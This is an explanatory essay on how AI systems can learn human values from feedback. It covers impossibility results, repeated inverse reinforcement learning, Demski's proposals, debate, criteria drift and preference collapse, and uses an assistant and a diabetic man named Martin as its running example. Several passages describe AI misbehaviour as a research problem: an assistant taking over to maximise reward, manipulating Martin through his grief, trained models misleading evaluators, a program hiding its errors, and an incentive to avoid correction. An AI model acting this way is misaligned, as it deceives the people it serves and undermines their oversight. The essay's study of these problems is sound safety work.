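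Talking to Martin doesn't escape the problem, because what he says is behaviour too. "I wish I hadn't eaten that" shows that he wants to eat less cake only if he is sincere. Conversation does make some assumptions easier to check, however. The assistant could propose to give more weight to what he says over breakfast than to what he orders at midnight, and ask whether he agrees. (If he withdraws his agreement at midnight, the assistant has a problem.)

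Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". It rules out learning goals from observation with only a preference for simplicity, but they hope a few modest assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

Suppose Martin's own choices earn him 8 out of 10 by his own standards, and the assistant could get him 10 by taking over. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant that only maximises his reward function will take over. This is why it should also be taught which methods are acceptable. The more it knows about what is good for Martin, the more overbearing it becomes, unless it also knows that he wants to run his own life. The two researchers acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

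### Corrections across many tasks

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour. A person's behaviour in a single task reveals little about their values, even if they make no mistakes. If fruit is both cheaper and healthier than cake, someone who buys fruit may care about price or health. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) therefore studies a learner that works for the same person on a series of tasks and receives a correction whenever it does badly.

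In each task, the total reward is θ + *R*. *R* is the goal of that task, which the learner knows, such as parking a car. θ is a list of *d* numbers that describe what the person cares about in every task, such as consideration for other drivers. The learner doesn't know θ, so it might park neatly and box in the neighbouring cars. It then learns as follows:

1. The learner keeps a region that contains every θ it considers possible.
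2. For each new task, it proposes the plan that would be best if the true θ lay at the centre of this region.
3. If the plan falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person objects and demonstrates the best plan.
4. The demonstration shows on which side of the centre the true θ lies. The learner discards the other half, encloses the rest in the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that fits around it, and continues.

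Each correction shrinks the volume of the ellipsoid by at least a fixed proportion, but the region always keeps a small neighbourhood of the true θ. The corrections must therefore run out at some point. If each number in θ lies between −1 and 1,

number of corrections ≤ 2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d* / ε)

With a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to 48 corrections for two numbers, about 1,060 for ten, and about 121,000 for a hundred. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that such an opponent can force any learner to make on the order of *d* log(1/ε) mistakes.

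A learner that can choose its own tasks does far better. It can vary the known reward until the person's choice changes. For example, it can ask how much closer to the shops a parking space would have to be before she blocked somebody's driveway for it. This is the halving method from the cut-off problem. Each demonstration shows what she would do in every situation, so ten demonstrations are enough to estimate every number in θ to within 0.001.

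The bound limits mistakes but does not guarantee that the learner ever finds θ. If the tasks are all alike, the learner can copy the first correction and never surprise the person again. An unfamiliar task could still expose large gaps in what it has learned, so a long period without complaints is poor evidence that a machine has learned someone's values.

Real people usually can't demonstrate a complete plan for every contingency, so Amin and colleagues also analyse single attempts. The person starts from the situation where the learner went wrong, because a fresh attempt might never reach it. Each attempt also depends partly on luck, so the learner collects a batch of corrections before it updates the region. This makes the bound much larger, roughly in proportion to 1/ε².

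The assumptions are demanding. The person's reward must stay the same and be a weighted sum of features the learner already knows. She must notice every shortfall above the tolerance and then demonstrate the best plan. Martin would violate most of these assumptions. If the assistant treated one midnight order as a perfect demonstration, it could discard the half of the region that contains his real wishes. Seeing many tasks helps the learner distinguish between the possible goals of a rational person, but it doesn't reveal which actions were mistakes. Amin and colleagues avoid that problem by assuming that the person makes no mistakes.

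### Feedback that the learner can reread

In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski drops the assumption that the person giving feedback is always right. He uses language learning as his model. Nobody can write down all the rules of English, the rules people do know have exceptions, and native speakers make mistakes. Children still learn to tell mistakes from correct usage, and some end up speaking better than their teachers. Similarly, Demski wants machines to learn how they should behave from evidence that is never fully reliable.

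His first requirement is that people should be able to say how sure they are of their feedback, and the learner should be able to revise its interpretation later. This follows if no feedback is perfect. Suppose the assistant assigns a 70% probability to "Never buy cake again" being a permanent ban, and 30% to it being a resolution for the week. A month later, Martin orders a birthday cake. If the chance of this order was 10% under a ban and 60% under a resolution, the probability of a ban falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18), or 28%.

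The assistant can make this revision only if it has kept Martin's sentence, because it would have nothing to reread if it had just deleted cake from its list. It might also conclude that Martin exaggerates after bad news, and then it should reconsider what he said about his brother.

That conclusion about how to interpret feedback could also be wrong. Demski therefore wants the machine to keep learning at every level. It should learn what Martin wants, how to find out what he wants, how to get better at finding out, and so on without end. People can't teach endless levels one by one, so a lesson at one level has to improve the others.

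He also wants people to be able to judge how a machine reasons. Suppose the assistant discovers that Martin orders less cake whenever it mentions his late wife. His blood tests improve and he is pleased, so feedback about results would reinforce the trick. Martin or his daughter would need to be able to reject the reasoning behind it, and the rejection should also cover similar tricks that the assistant hasn't tried yet. If a separate program judges the assistant's reasoning, people must be able to correct that program too.

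Demski sketched a design built from *quantilizers*, which choose at random among good options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose one in 1,000 of the plans a person might make is disastrous. A program that picks at random from the top 5% of these plans will pick a disastrous one at most 2% of the time (0.001 / 0.05), while a program that takes the top plan could pick a disastrous one every time if its scores are wrong. In the sketch, quantilizers also choose the scores and settings of other quantilizers. Demski acknowledged that the design doesn't let later lessons change the meaning of earlier feedback. A harmful component could also plant subtle faults in its successors and disappear before anyone could object.

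Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman on the AI Alignment Forum, doubts that language is a good model. Newspapers and novels have different standards, so there is no single correct usage for a learner to approach. The objection is fair and seems to apply even more strongly to morality. Jérémy adds that two machines that examine their own reasoning may reach different conclusions. The reviewers also point out that the proposal doesn't show that its requirements are necessary for safety, though Demski argued in a later post that they are important.

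People may also be bad at giving feedback on the higher levels. Martin knows whether he minds a lie about the bakery, but he would probably have no useful opinion on how the assistant should revise its methods for revising its methods. A system that has a decent idea of what being helpful means and keeps accepting corrections might never need his opinion on that.

### Explanations that no approval can rule out

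In the later post *Complete Feedback*, Demski argues that the kind of feedback people can give matters more than the amount. Feedback is partial if people can comment on some things, such as the learner's answers, but not on the learner's explanations of those comments. It is complete if they can comment on the explanations too.

Suppose the assistant has two explanations for Martin's approval. The first is that he approves of purchases that fit his wishes. The second is that his wishes are whatever makes him press "approve", however the assistant brings it about. If both predict all of his first 1,000 reactions equally well, those reactions don't change the odds between them. If Martin sometimes approves by mistake, his reactions can even favor the second explanation, because under it his mistaken approvals also reflect his wishes. Martin could reject the second explanation in one sentence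 if he had a way to comment on it.

Demski argues that partial feedback never rules out all unwanted explanations like this one. He doesn't think complete feedback would be enough on its own either.

Today's neural networks contain nothing close to a list of explanations from which a supervisor could strike one out. She can judge the reasoning that a language model writes down, but penalizing that reasoning may teach the model to write something else. Anthropic researchers came a little closer to striking out an explanation when they intervened on Claude's internal activity to suppress its recognition of tests.

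### When wrong answers convince

Feedback on answers also fails when the person can't tell which answers are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about long texts or completed programming tasks. After ordinary RLHF, which wasn't intended to make the model deceptive, it convinced people more often but wasn't right more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs.

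An example shows why a developer might miss this. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and evaluators approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they approve 40 right ones and 20 wrong ones. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that evaluators approve 64% of them, approvals rise from 60 to 72. The developer sees an improvement, but the model's answers are no more accurate than before, and the share of approved answers that are right has dropped from 67% to 56%.

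Time pressure made the evaluators' job harder, and a supervisor who could ask follow-up questions might have caught more of the errors. She could also get help from other models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. Two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, and software checked their quotations against the text. People who followed the debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't have it.

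So persuasive models can help an evaluator if they argue against each other and she can check some of what they say. But each question in that experiment had a right answer in the story. If Martin's daughter wants him to give up cake and he doesn't, a debate could correct their beliefs about blood sugar, but no hidden text settles which of them should get their way.

Another reply is to have the learner allow for what the evaluator could see. Suppose a programmer approves two programs that both seem to work, but one hides its error messages. A learner that ignores her point of view may conclude that she doesn't mind hidden errors. A learner that allows for the fact that she never saw the messages can conclude that she likes programs that work and believed that the one hiding its errors did. This requires an accurate account of her beliefs, which is hard to get, and a mistake would lead the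 learner to dismiss feedback that she meant.

### Standards that change during the judging

Even a careful evaluator may not know her own standards when she starts. Someone who checks a model's letters of condolence may discover only at the tenth letter that she can't stand a cheerful tone. In *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) call this "criteria drift", a term from work by Shankar and colleagues. People refine their standards by judging examples, so a method that collects their preferences once may record standards they later abandon.

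Answers can change for worse reasons too, such as tiredness or the order of the questions. If a woman judges 200 letters and her standards change after the 50th, a quarter of her judgements are out of date. A developer could ask her to judge 20 of the early letters again, mixed in with the last ones. If most of her reversals go in the same direction and she can explain them, her standards have probably changed. If they go in both directions, the choices were probably close or she was tired.

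An interactive supervisor can report a change as soon as she notices it, which is an advantage over a finished dataset. But she may adjust to the model, as some of Wekinator's users did. For example, after reading a thousand cheerful letters, she might stop noticing their tone.

People may be wrong about what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Slovic and Tversky in which people decided what the rational choice was, heard an argument for one of the answers, and sometimes reversed their decision. A learner could trust the first judgement because nobody had influenced it, or the second because the person had thought longer. That choice is a normative assumption, and if people disagree about it, their feedback won't settle it.

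### Whose values count

Disagreement among millions of people is a much bigger problem than one person's changing standards. Training a single reward model on everyone's comparisons can lead to what Zent and colleagues call preference collapse, in which the model learns preferences that no group holds.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to do about her diabetic father's cake, and three equally large groups of people rank three possible answers:

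| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Let him decide | Hide the cake | Call his doctor |
| Group 2 | Hide the cake | Call his doctor | Let him decide |
| Group 3 | Call his doctor | Let him decide | Hide the cake |

Two thirds of these people prefer letting him decide to hiding the cake, two thirds prefer hiding it to calling the doctor, and two thirds prefer calling the doctor to letting him decide. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because they form a cycle. If people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, however many such comparisons they make. The reward model therefore rates the three answers as equally good, even though each person has a clear ranking.

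A single supervisor gives more consistent feedback, but the model then learns her values and applies them to everyone. Zent and colleagues describe several alternatives from research on pluralism. A model could adapt to each user, present a range of reasonable views, or match the spread of opinion in a population. Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable and which population to match. Adapting to each user also works badly when the answer affects other people.

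Zent and colleagues would rather have people deliberate, and they think online communities are a good place for it. They mean groups with a shared identity and established norms, which may include the members of a long-running forum but not ChatGPT's users. Such groups already argue about standards, have ways to settle disputes, and see how a model affects their own work. Wikipedia's editors, for example, have labelled data, built models that assess the quality of edits, and checked the results. In another project, people connected with a food donation service helped design a model for distributing the food, and its allocations were better than the service's earlier ones.

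These examples show that groups can help shape a model for a purpose they share. But the paper is a position paper, so it doesn't test whether deliberation produces better feedback than voting. A model may also affect people outside the community that trains it. For example, a cyclists' forum could thoughtfully agree that riding on pavements is acceptable, even though pedestrians would hate it. Some communities may not want to take part at all. Zent and colleagues cite the use of language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit discussion forum, as a case in which researchers harmed a community by not putting its members and their values first.

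### Norms and reasons

People can often agree on rules without agreeing on values. Demski describes norms as the result of complex negotiation between people, so they needn't follow from maximising any one set of values. Martin and his daughter may never agree on how much a slice of cake is worth, but they could still agree that she won't lie to him about it and that he will show her his test results. A machine could follow both rules without resolving their disagreement. Norms also tend to prohibit actions rather than prescribe them, which leaves people room to pursue different goals.

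A widely shared norm can still be bad. In the early 1960s, most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By the end of the 1970s, nearly all preferred to tell them. A machine that had learned the earlier norm from careful, consistent feedback would have reliably hidden diagnoses from patients.

Feedback that includes reasons may work better when such changes occur. If doctors had explained that they hid the diagnosis to spare patients distress, a machine could have looked for patients who were more distressed by not knowing. Reasons also carry over to new cases, as Kutasov and colleagues found when they added ethical explanations to their training examples.

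People don't always know their own reasons, though, and two reasons can support the same rule but disagree in unusual cases. Martin may object to lies about the bakery because he values honesty or because he wants to decide for himself. Suppose the assistant truthfully reads him a list of diabetic complications every time he opens the bakery's page. He has grounds to complain if he wants to decide for himself, but not if he only cares about honesty. A supervisor can test the assistant on such a case to find out which reason it has learned, and she can explain her answer if it gets the case wrong.

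### From one person's wishes to everyone's

There is good reason for optimism when the task is limited. The assistant only needs to understand Martin's values well enough that he can correct its remaining errors before they do much harm. He can easily send back an unwanted cake, for example. The assistant can start with what language models have already learned about people and get the rest from his objections and explanations, which will change as his wishes do.

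Hopeful researchers think this approach could extend to powerful machines. People could guide the machines as they go, without first working out a complete theory of human values, just as steering a car by watching the road is much easier than planning every turn of the wheel before setting off. When questions become too hard for people alone, AI tools could help them understand what is at stake. On this view, humanity would also have dealt with the simpler and more urgent questions before it reached the ones that nobody could answer.

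Doubters reply that people must remain able to correct the assistant. An assistant that simply maximises its current estimate of Martin's wishes has a reason to avoid correction, because the purchases it would make under a revised estimate look worse by the current one. Assistance games weaken this incentive by keeping the assistant unsure of the goal, but it must assign realistic probabilities to the possible goals.

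A driver also knows where she wants to go, but nobody knows in the same way how much people alive today owe to those who will live in 500 years, so the people correcting a machine on that question would be unsure themselves. Some decisions can't be reversed, so later feedback can't undo one that a machine makes on a mistaken view of what people value. Avoiding mistakes in familiar tasks is weak evidence about how the machine will handle such a decision.

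Neither side has a proof. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies to people as much as to machines, yet people learn a great deal about what others value from patchy and inconsistent feedback. They can do this because they start with shared assumptions about what a sensible person wants. A child has much the same needs and feelings as her parents, while a language model has read what parents and children wrote. If the model has learned most of the shared assumptions from that text, interactive feedback may only have to fill in the details. No experiment has yet shown how many it learns this way, or whether it would rely on them in situations unlike any that people have described.
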